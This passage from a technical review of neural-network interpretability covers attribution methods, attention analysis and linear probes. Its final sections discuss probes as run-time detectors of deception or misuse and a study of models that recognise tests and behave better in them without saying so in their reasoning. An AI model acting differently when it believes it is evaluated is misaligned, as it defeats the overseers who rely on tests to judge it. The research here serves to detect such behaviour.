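Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was near chance. But the image results are less informative about how people use heatmaps, because the researchers tested single pixels and people usually look at regions.

Attribution scores are still reliable for some purposes. Plain gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input, wherever the gradient exists. The scores of a complete attribution add up to the difference between the output and the reference output, which is useful if one wants to explain that difference. If a method gives zero to inputs that the function ignores, as integrated gradients and interventional SHAP do, a nonzero score shows that the output depends on that input somewhere in the input space, barring numerical error.

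The theorem is stated for continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. It doesn't directly apply to a token that is either present or absent. It also doesn't cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM isn't generally complete, but that isn't evidence that Grad-CAM predicts the effect of changes any better.

The most direct way to find out what a change to the input does is to make the change and rerun the network. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough runs will reliably detect sensitivity if we know a limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether 5% changes to ten inputs change the output by 1%. The test finds over 90% of sensitive models and raises no false alarms. The worst-case number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so attribution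 scores may still help in choosing which changes to try first.

### From input scores to internals

Because of implementation invariance, even a perfectly faithful map of the inputs says little about how a network computes its output. We can rebuild the small network with two different hidden units:

- g1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- g2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- f = g1 − g2

The output is still the smaller of x1 + x2 and 1, so integrated gradients and exact SHAP give the same scores as before. But at (1, 0.5, 1) the hidden activations are now 1.5 and 0.5. Setting g2 to zero raises the output to 1.5, whereas setting h1 to zero in the original network changes nothing because h1 is already zero. We can infer from the scores for x1 and x2 that some route must carry information from each of them to the output, but this is true of both networks.

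Scoring hidden units directly gets closer to the mechanism. *Playing the Network Backward* notes that researchers now use attribution to find circuits, groups of internal components that work together on a task. The impossibility theorem can apply to these scores too, because everything after a layer is a function of that layer's activations. If that function is flexible enough, a score of zero from integrated gradients or SHAP doesn't guarantee that changing a unit would leave the output unchanged. Researchers can use the scores to choose which components to ablate, but they need the ablation to learn how those components affect the output, and other methods to learn what information they hold.

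## Attention analysis

Integrated gradients, SHAP and Grad-CAM all need extra calculations to produce their scores. A transformer already computes attention weights when it produces an output, so attention analysis doesn't require choosing a reference input or a way to remove a word. The method doesn't apply to the small network, which has no attention module. In networks that do have attention, it is hard to work out what a weight means.

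### From queries and keys to weights

An attention head receives one vector for each token and multiplies it by three learned matrices, which give the token a query, a key and a value. To find how much position i takes from position j, the head computes the dot product of i's query and j's key and divides it by √d, where d is the number of entries in the query. It then applies a function called softmax to these scores:

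αᵢⱼ = exp(scoreᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(scoreᵢₗ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight, sums the results, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the output to the residual stream at position i. A token's weight is therefore the fraction of its value vector that the head copies to position i.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as scores of 2, 1 and 0. A token can get a high weight because it matches the query well, or because it matches poorly but the other tokens match even worse. Since the weights must add up to 1, a head always assigns weight to some tokens, even if none has anything useful to copy.

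### Matching heads to grammar

The simplest analysis is to look at where each head puts its attention weight. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) did this for BERT's 144 heads on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four heads put, on average, more than half their weight on the previous token, and five put that much on the next token. Other heads spread their weight widely, with at most 10% on any one word.

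They also tested whether heads track grammar. For each word in a set of annotated newspaper sentences, they took the other word with the highest attention weight as the head's prediction of a grammatically related word. For each relation, they compared the best head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word.

| Relation | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
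| Determiner to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Verb particle to its verb | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Noun modifier to its noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The last column shows that the 70.4% for noun modifiers is no better than always choosing the next word, so it isn't evidence that the head tracks grammar. Picking the best of 144 heads also inflates the results slightly, but not enough to explain a gap of over 40 points from the baseline. No single head does well across all grammatical relations. A classifier trained on the attention weights of all the heads, together with word vectors, was 77% accurate at identifying which word each word depends on.

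These results show that some heads' attention weights correspond to grammatical relations, but not that the heads copy grammatical information or that BERT's predictions depend on it.

### Tracing weights back to the input

By the later layers, attention has already mixed information between positions, so a high weight on a position may have little to do with the token originally there. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout to correct for this in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They average the weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix W. Since the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward, they replace W with 0.5W + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix. They then multiply the matrices of successive layers. This is equivalent to multiplying the weights along each path from an input token to a later position and adding up the results,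 as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains.

Suppose a text has two tokens, p and q. In layer 1, position p gives weight 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to q, while position q attends only to itself. In layer 2, position p gives 0.8 to itself and 0.2 to q. After the correction for the residual stream, p's weights on itself and q are 0.6 and 0.4 in layer 1, and 0.9 and 0.1 in layer 2. Information from token q can reach position p through p itself (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36) or through position q (0.1 × 1 = 0.1), so q's rollout score is 0.46, compared with a raw weight of 0.2 in layer 2.

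Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow from a token to a position. The narrowest pipe on each path limits the flow along that path, so q gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by replacing it with a filler token. In the last layer, the rank correlation with importance was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But raw weights from the first layer reached 0.69. For a sentiment model based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, they compared the scores with gradients, and the last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects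 that these tests lack a measure of relevance independent of the network, and that they compare rollout with raw attention but not with any established attribution method.

Rollout needs further correction in models that generate text from left to right, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In an example with three tokens and two layers, where every position spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, rollout for the last position gives the first token 0.32 and the second 0.24. The first token scores higher only because more paths lead back to it. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge this bias and recommend adjusting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

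Rollout also gives the same map whichever output is being explained. Newer methods for vision transformers multiply attention weights by the gradient of a class score to make the map specific to that class. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes rollout as empirically motivated but lacking a theoretical justification.

### Value vectors and attention sinks

A token's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight multiplied by its value vector. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 10 contributes a vector of length 1. Ranking the two by weight puts the first far ahead, although the second contributes about 11 times as much.

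*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures the length of the weighted vector, after the head's final matrix is applied, instead of the weight alone. The example above exaggerates the problem. In BERT, the vectors' lengths before weighting typically fall within about 22% of their average for a given head, though in the most variable head they range from 0.96 to 12.66. But the lengths are systematically shorter for common words, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between the length of a word's vector and the word's position in a list from most to least frequent. The same correlation for the weights is only 0.06. So BERT discounts common words, but an analyst who looks only at the weights would miss this.

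The largest discrepancy concerns the separator token, which marks the end of each passage in BERT's input. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues found that it receives over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. It appears twice in a typical input of 128 tokens, so an even spread would give each copy less than 1%. Heads at the separator's own position put over 90% of their attention on separators, so they collect very little from the passage that other heads could use.

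Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a head attends to the separator when its usual function doesn't apply, and that doing so has little effect. The head that links direct objects to verbs, for example, mostly attends to the separator when the current word isn't a noun. They also found that from layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to separators barely affect BERT's predictions. Measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues support this explanation. For separators, attention weight and vector length have a rank correlation of −0.69, so high weights tend to fall on short vectors and move little information. For ordinary words the correlation is −0.06.

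Researchers now call tokens like this attention sinks. Leaving them out of a heatmap and rescaling the other weights can make a nearly inactive head look strongly focused. For example, if a head gives the separator 0.98 and two words 0.015 and 0.005, rescaling changes the words' weights to 0.75 and 0.25.

Vector lengths also gave better results than weights on a task with a known answer. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues guessed which German word corresponds to each English word by picking the one with the largest weight or the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths. Matching the weights to the English word the model was reading, rather than the one it was about to produce, made a larger difference, lowering the error with weights alone from 47.7% to 29.8%.

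A vector's length still doesn't measure its importance. Two value vectors of length 10, each with a weight of 0.1, cancel if they point in opposite directions. A long vector may also lie in a direction that later layers don't use, just as the small network's output doesn't depend on h2.

### The dispute over explanation

In 2019, several groups tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The case against them, which Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, made most forcefully, has four premises:

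1. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters.
2. If they explain a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction.
3. The weights often disagree with other measures.
4. Very different weights often lead to the same prediction.

Most of their tests used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions, followed by a single attention layer. They compared the attention weights with gradients. On the text classification tasks, the average rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the recurrent network mixing information between words before the attention layer, which is the problem rollout is meant to address in transformers.

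To test the fourth premise, Jain and Wallace changed a trained network's attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same predicted probability of a positive review, 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed that probability by 0.006. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words are enough to indicate the diagnosis.

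Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the evidence of disagreement with other measures but reject the second premise. They regard attention as one possible explanation among several, so the existence of another doesn't make it false. Alternatives are also easy to find when the output is a single number. Suppose three words would give scores of 4, 2 and 0 if each had all the weight. Weights of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45 average to a score of 2, but so do weights of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The average film review in the data has 179 words, which allows far more ways to reach the same score.

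Wiegreffe and Pinter also challenge the evidence for the fourth premise. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any one trained model would produce them all. They concede that these weights may be unlikely under the model's attention module. So Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while making their attention as different as possible. On four datasets, these models classified about as well as the originals, with attention that differed by 0.41 to 0.51 out of a maximum of 0.69. These alternatives were less extreme than those found text by text, but the results still support a weaker form of the fourth premise.

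Wiegreffe and Pinter then asked whether the alternative weights were equally informative. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and combines the words using fixed weights from another model. The table gives the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
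| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Weights from the original models helped on every dataset, so they pick out informative words. Weights from the alternative models were much worse on three of the four. But this doesn't show which weights are faithful to their own model. On the long film reviews, the alternative model scored 0.905, even though its weights were nearly useless to the simple network. Its recurrent layer had probably moved the evidence to other positions, where its attention could use it but a network that processes each word in isolation couldn't. The original model may do this too, to a lesser degree.

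Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoid the question of alternatives by setting some attention weights to zero, rescaling the rest to add up to 1, and checking whether the predicted class changes. In their main models, removing the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But on each of four datasets, at least 84% of the texts kept the same class whichever of the two weights was removed. This result alone is weak evidence against attention as an explanation, since other sentences may support the same class.

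Their second test allows for this by removing attention weights from the top of a ranking until the predicted class changes. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking the weights by size with ranking them by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking changed the class with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without any mixing, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

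The gradient has an advantage here because it reflects the value vector and everything the network does afterwards, while the attention weight reflects neither. Serrano and Smith tested only whether attention identifies which vectors entering the attention layer are important. This is easier than explaining the role of the original words, but attention often failed to do it.

The critics are right about faithfulness, at least for these recurrent networks. A high weight on a word doesn't show that the model made its prediction because of that word. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that their results should caution anyone looking for a single faithful account, but they defend attention as a source of plausible explanations. *There is More to Attention* (2025) likewise argues that an explanation can help users without being strictly faithful. That standard is reasonable for a user interface, but not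 for evidence about a network's internals. None of these experiments tested transformers, where every layer has several heads and the objection about mixing applies repeatedly.

### Why a head attends where it does

Recent work often asks a narrower question than the 2019 dispute, namely which features cause a particular head to give a particular token a high weight. The score before softmax is a dot product, so it splits neatly into parts. If we write the activation at each of the two positions as a sum of dictionary latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs of latents. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the formula, which treats the normalisation step only approximately:

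score = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ sᵢⱼ + bias terms

Here zᵢ is the strength of latent i at the attending position, zⱼ is the strength of latent j at the position it attends to, and sᵢⱼ is a fixed number that depends only on the head's weights and the two latents' directions. If the strengths are 2 and 3 and sᵢⱼ is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Whether this raises the attention weight depends on the other tokens. If their scores all rise by 3 too, softmax cancels the effect.

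The number of pairs is a practical obstacle, because a dictionary with 10,000 latents has 100 million possible pairs for each head, although only a few latents are active at once. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead looked for a few small groups of directions in which queries and keys match. In large language models, they found such groups for categories of meaning and for features that bind items together, and used them to divide up attention scores.

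Knowing where a head attends may reveal little about what it copies. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that the features that determine the attention score may differ from the ones that matter for the output. For instance, a head could find a word by its grammatical role and copy its meaning.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces the role of attention heads in a model that has to produce the opposite of "large". Features for "large" and "opposite" at an earlier position raise the attention it receives from a later one. The heads then copy the representation to the later position, and their value and output matrices turn "large" into "small". The paper concludes that these heads carry out the routing rather than merely correlating with the answer. This kind of trace is much stronger evidence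 than a high attention weight because it identifies both what the heads respond to and what they copy, but it doesn't show whether the model would fail without them.

To find that out, one has to change a head and run the rest of the network. Setting the head's output to zero tests whether anything later depends on it. Changing the attention weights while keeping the value vectors tests the routing alone. Swapping in the head's output from another input tests whether it carries a particular piece of information. Kobayashi and colleagues cite two 2019 studies in which removing some of a transformer's heads left its performance unchanged or improved it. But like x2 in the small network, a head can contribute to an output and still seem unnecessary if another head makes up for its loss.

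### What the weights leave out

Attention weights describe only how information moves between positions, not what the MLPs do. Suppose an MLP responds to "Paris" by adding information about France to the vector at that position, and a later head copies this information to the end of the prompt. The weights would show that the head read from the position of "Paris", but not that it copied information about France or that an MLP had added it. Rollout has the same limitation because it multiplies attention matrices without accounting for the MLPs between them.

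Attention weights also don't show what information a head copies from a token. A head with a weight of 0.9 on "keys" could be copying that the word is plural, that it is a noun, or that it relates to locks. That information is in the value vector, and analysing that vector requires a method that works on activations.

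## Probes

Probes work on activations directly, so they can test whether the vector at "keys" encodes that the word is plural. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted probes to the layers of several image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers because probes take readings throughout a network without changing it.

### Training a probe

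Suppose we want to know whether a layer represents the number (singular or plural) of a sentence's subject. We collect a few thousand labelled sentences, run the network on each, and save the activation at one layer and one token. The network's weights stay fixed. We then fit a classifier to some of the saved activations and measure its accuracy on the rest. The usual choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of "plural" from an activation h as

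p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. This penalty, called regularisation, matters because activations often have thousands of dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, some choice of w will usually fit any labels. If we try many layers and keep the best, we need fresh data for the final test, since the best score is partly due to luck.

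Alain and Bengio trained their probes to predict the same classes as the network itself. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block. The error fell because later layers arranged the information about the photograph so that a linear classifier could use it. Later layers can't have had more of that information, because each layer gets all its information from the one before.

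Even untrained layers can improve a probe's accuracy. On images of handwritten digits, passing the pixels through layers with random weights lowered the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A probe's accuracy on a trained network is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy on an untrained copy to compare it with.

Of the main alternatives to logistic regression, difference in means learns the least. It subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones, and scores a new activation by projecting it onto the resulting direction. It needs no optimisation and is less prone to overfitting when labels are scarce, but it ignores how the units vary together.

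An MLP probe adds one or more hidden layers, so it can find properties that a linear probe misses, such as the two features stored in the single number a − b. Davies and Khakzar note that nonlinear storage is more likely in early and middle layers, since only the final layer has to make the classes linearly separable. However, a flexible probe may compute a property itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. Their extreme case is a captioning system that trains a language model on the output of a frozen image encoder. The language model is formally a probe, but the quality of the captions depends heavily on its own abilities.

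All of these probes take a single vector, but evidence for a property such as "this conversation asks for something dangerous" may appear at any token. Averaging the activations over 1,000 tokens gives each token 0.1% of the weight, which can hide evidence found in only a few of them. An attention-pooled probe learns a query vector, uses it to weight the tokens by softmax as an attention head does, and classifies the weighted average. It can give most of the weight to a few relevant tokens, but it has more parameters to fit.

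### Decodable, therefore used?

Suppose each input of the small network is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The hidden unit h1 is then 1 if x1 and x2 are both 0, and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 unless x1 and x2 are both 0.

A probe recovers x3 perfectly from h2. It can only use h1 to predict x1. In the quarter of cases where h1 is 1, x1 must be 0. In the other three quarters, x1 is 1 two thirds of the time, so the best guess is 1. The best possible accuracy for x1 is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 75%, however flexible the probe is.

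| Input | Best probe accuracy | How often flipping the input changes the output |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 75% | 50% |
| x2 | 75% | 50% |
| x3 | 100% | 0% |

Ranking the inputs by probe accuracy puts the only irrelevant one first. People who infer from a probe that a network uses a property are relying on an argument like this:

1. A probe predicts the property accurately on held-out data.
2. If so, the activations contain information about the property itself. The probe did not simply learn the task, or rely on something that happens to go along with the property.
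3. If the activations contain information about a property, the rest of the network uses it.
4. So the network's output depends on the property.

For x3, the first two premises are true and the third is false. The example also shows that low probe accuracy doesn't imply that the network ignores a feature, because x1 is hard to decode but affects half the outputs.

The third premise fails in trained networks too. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help with the task. Yet probes decoded tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data. Much of the information came from the networks' initial, ready-made word vectors. Across four types of network, starting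 from random word vectors instead lowered accuracy from 75–84% to 60–63%, where guessing gives 50%.

Decodability is still some evidence that the network uses the information, because activations have limited room and training puts some pressure on the network to keep useful information there. But the network may use it on other inputs, at other tokens, or in a task it learned earlier.

### Checking that the probe didn't learn the task

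Premise 2 is doubtful whenever a probe can memorise. If activations identify the current word, a flexible probe can learn a list of words and their parts of speech, even if the network represents nothing about grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. "Dog" might get label 17 wherever it occurs. Since the labels have no pattern, the probe can only memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

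They applied this to ELMo, an early language model, with 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by over 20 on the random one, which is a good reason to prefer the linear probe here. Selectivity can also change comparisons between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with both tasks.

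The choice of control task matters, however. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, while its real part of speech depends on context, so the random task may be too simple for a good comparison. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that selectivity seems to be misleading for its own probe, which prompts the language model for the label. The probe scored 74.48% on the control task, making it the least selective one tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this to the assumption that activations can't contain the information a random task needs. In fact, they contain the word's identity, which is all that the random labels depend on.

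Memorisation is less of a concern for a difference-in-means direction that researchers compute on one dataset and apply unchanged to another. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares such directions with random directions and with directions computed from shuffled labels. It divides each comparison by the spread of that control's scores, because the two controls differ more in spread than in average.

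Another remedy is to measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for p = 0.9.

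Bob also needs the probe. In the version that is easiest to run, Alice sends a small first block of labels without using a probe. Both of them train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks assigns. A property that a probe can learn from few examples gets a short code.

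On ELMo's first layer, a large MLP probe scored 97.5% for part of speech and 91.9% for the control task, which uses random labels, but the code was 96 kilobits long for part of speech and 515 for the control task. On the word vectors that enter the network, the probe was more accurate for the random labels than for the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code for the real labels was still shorter (173 kilobits against 302). Code length also varied less than accuracy across ten probe designs, so researchers don't have to search for a selective probe.

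Neither remedy helps with premise 3. The small network's activations contain x3 so plainly that it would have a very short code, but the output still does not depend on x3.

### Removing the property

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested premise 3 on BERT by repeatedly training linear probes and deleting the directions the probes learned, a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words before and after the deletions, and the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

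| Deleted property | Probe accuracy | Words, before | Words, after | Words, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The last row is the real-world counterpart of x3, because BERT does no worse without information that a probe can easily find. The lack of correlation between probe accuracy and importance is weaker evidence, because it rests on only six properties. The results also depend on whether BERT's input includes the word it is predicting, as it did in these tests. When that word was hidden, deleting information about the *ends* of phrases lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for deleting random directions.

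Deletion may remove more than the intended property. In the small network, x1 and x2 affect only h1, so deleting x1 means holding h1 constant, which deletes x2 too. Elazar and colleagues check for this by giving the network the correct labels for the deleted property, retraining its last step, and seeing whether performance recovers. The small network would fail this check, because with h1 constant and the true x1 supplied, one could predict the output correctly only 75% of the time.

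INLP is especially prone to this problem. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations to delete grammatical relations such as "subject" and "object". *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and compared INLP with mean projection, which deletes one difference-in-means direction per label. Word prediction accuracy was 94.1% before any deletion. The table shows the accuracy after each deletion and, in brackets, after deleting the same number of random directions.

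| Deleted property | INLP | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) |
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) |

With INLP, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so the test gave no evidence that BERT uses them. The number of directions deleted probably explains this. The control for grammatical relations deleted 779 random directions, enough to remove all 768 dimensions, while INLP's directions probably overlap and leave part of the space intact. Mean projection needed only 41 directions, and deleting that many random directions had almost no effect. BERT does seem to use all three properties, but much less than the INLP figures suggest. LEACE, another method that provably removes everything a linear probe could find,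 gave similar results.

Removing all linear traces of a property doesn't stop later layers from recovering it nonlinearly. There is also a trade-off between deleting a property completely and leaving others intact. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* measured both in BERT by training separate probes to check the altered activations. No method did well on both measures at every layer, and methods that delete a property were far less reliable than methods that change its value, such as from singular to plural. As with ablation in general, an unchanged output may also mean that the network has a second copy of the information.

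### Steering along the probe's direction

Steering adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation, instead of deleting the property, to test whether the output changes as expected. In the small network, the difference in means for x3 is (0, 5), and adding any multiple of it leaves the output unchanged. The difference in means for x1 is (−0.5, 0). On the input (0, 0, 1), adding it lowers h1 from 1 to 0.5 and raises the output from 0 to 0.5. Steering thus correctly shows that the output depends on x1 but not on x3.

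But the difference in means for x2 is also (−0.5, 0). A successful steering experiment shows that the direction affects the output, but it doesn't show that the direction represents the property the researcher had in mind. Strong steering can also take the network outside its normal range. Raising h1 to 3 gives an output of −2, which no input between 0 and 1 can produce, so we learn little about how the network works on real inputs.

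### Why the weights are not the signal

Steering along the weights w of a logistic regression probe can go wrong, even though the probe itself uses those weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explained why in 2014, for classifiers of brain recordings, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*.

Suppose a layer has two units, a1 = s + d and a2 = d, where s is the property we want to decode and d is an unrelated disturbance. The best weights for the probe are 1 and −1, because a1 − a2 = s. The second unit contains no information about s, but it gets as much weight as the first because the probe uses it to cancel d.

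Statisticians call a2 a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a good model corrects for this by giving age a nonzero weight. They point out that integrated gradients and SHAP also give suppressors nonzero scores. These scores correctly show that the model uses age, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from them that age is linked to the disease.

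So there are two directions for each property. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses the term *filter* for the best direction for detecting a property, and *pattern* for the direction in which activations move when the property changes. In the example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). The two coincide only if the activations vary equally in every direction. For a single probe, one can recover the pattern from the weights with a formula that *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) takes from the 2014 paper:

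pattern ∝ Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If s and d are independent with variance 1, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0).

Difference in means gives the pattern directly. If s is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), because d averages out. This direction is worse than the filter at detecting s. If d follows a normal distribution, a1 alone identifies s 84% of the time, while a1 − a2 is always right. The direction is better for interventions, because adding (1, 0) raises s by 1 and leaves d unchanged, whereas adding (1, −1) raises s by 2 and lowers d by 1.

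The same example helps explain the results for BERT. Deleting the filter direction leaves (s + 2d)/2 in both units, and a new probe can still guess s correctly from this 69% of the time. INLP would therefore also delete the remaining direction, which removes d. Deleting the pattern direction instead removes s in one step and keeps d.

However, the pattern's accuracy depends on the choice of examples. If d happens to be 0.5 higher on average in the positive examples, the difference in means becomes (2.5, 0.5), which mixes the property with the disturbance.

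### Shortcuts and new data

A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones. Suppose that in our training data for the small network, x1 and x3 always happen to be equal. A probe for x1 will then rely on h2 and score 100%, compared with the 75% possible when the inputs are independent. The held-out examples have the same coincidence, so they don't reveal the problem. On new data with independent inputs, the probe is right half the time.

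Such coincidences are common in language. A probe for the number of a sentence's subject may instead be detecting the number of the noun nearest the verb, if the two usually agree in the training data. They differ in "the boy with the keys", where the subject is singular but the nearest noun is plural. For the probes that checked its interventions, *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* selected sentences in which the two were independent. Ravichander and colleagues made sure that the words that carried the label in the training sentences didn't appear in the test sentences, so memorising them couldn't help. These precautions work only for shortcuts that somebody has anticipated, but testing on data from a different source can catch others.

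### Probes as detectors

The problem with premise 3 doesn't matter when a probe is used to flag deception or misuse while a model is running, because the probe only needs to predict it. If x3 stood for misuse, a probe on h2 would catch every case, even though the output doesn't depend on x3. Probes also take little compute. For an activation with 5,000 numbers, a linear probe takes about 5,000 multiplications, while a model with 27 billion weights takes roughly 27 billion for each token.

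Researchers usually score detectors by AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A high AUC may not be enough when the target is rare. For example, a probe might catch 95% of misuse and wrongly flag 1% of everything else. If one conversation in 10,000 is misuse, then in a million conversations the probe would catch 95 of the 100 bad ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. It could select conversations for a more resource-intensive check, but its flags alone wouldn't justify blocking users.

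Labels are another difficulty, because a researcher may not know when a model is deceiving someone or what it has recognised about its situation. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied this problem for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in ordinary use. Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, which can miss a lot. The paper cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned them spontaneously only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

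Donnelly and colleagues got labels by training Qwen3.5-27B, an open language model, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it classified its situation as a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. Under one system prompt, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, and in 14.8% of answers to messages from real users. Telling the model it was being evaluated raised the rate on a set of harmful requests from 5.0% to 94.3%, which suggests that the symbol tracks how the model classifies its situation.

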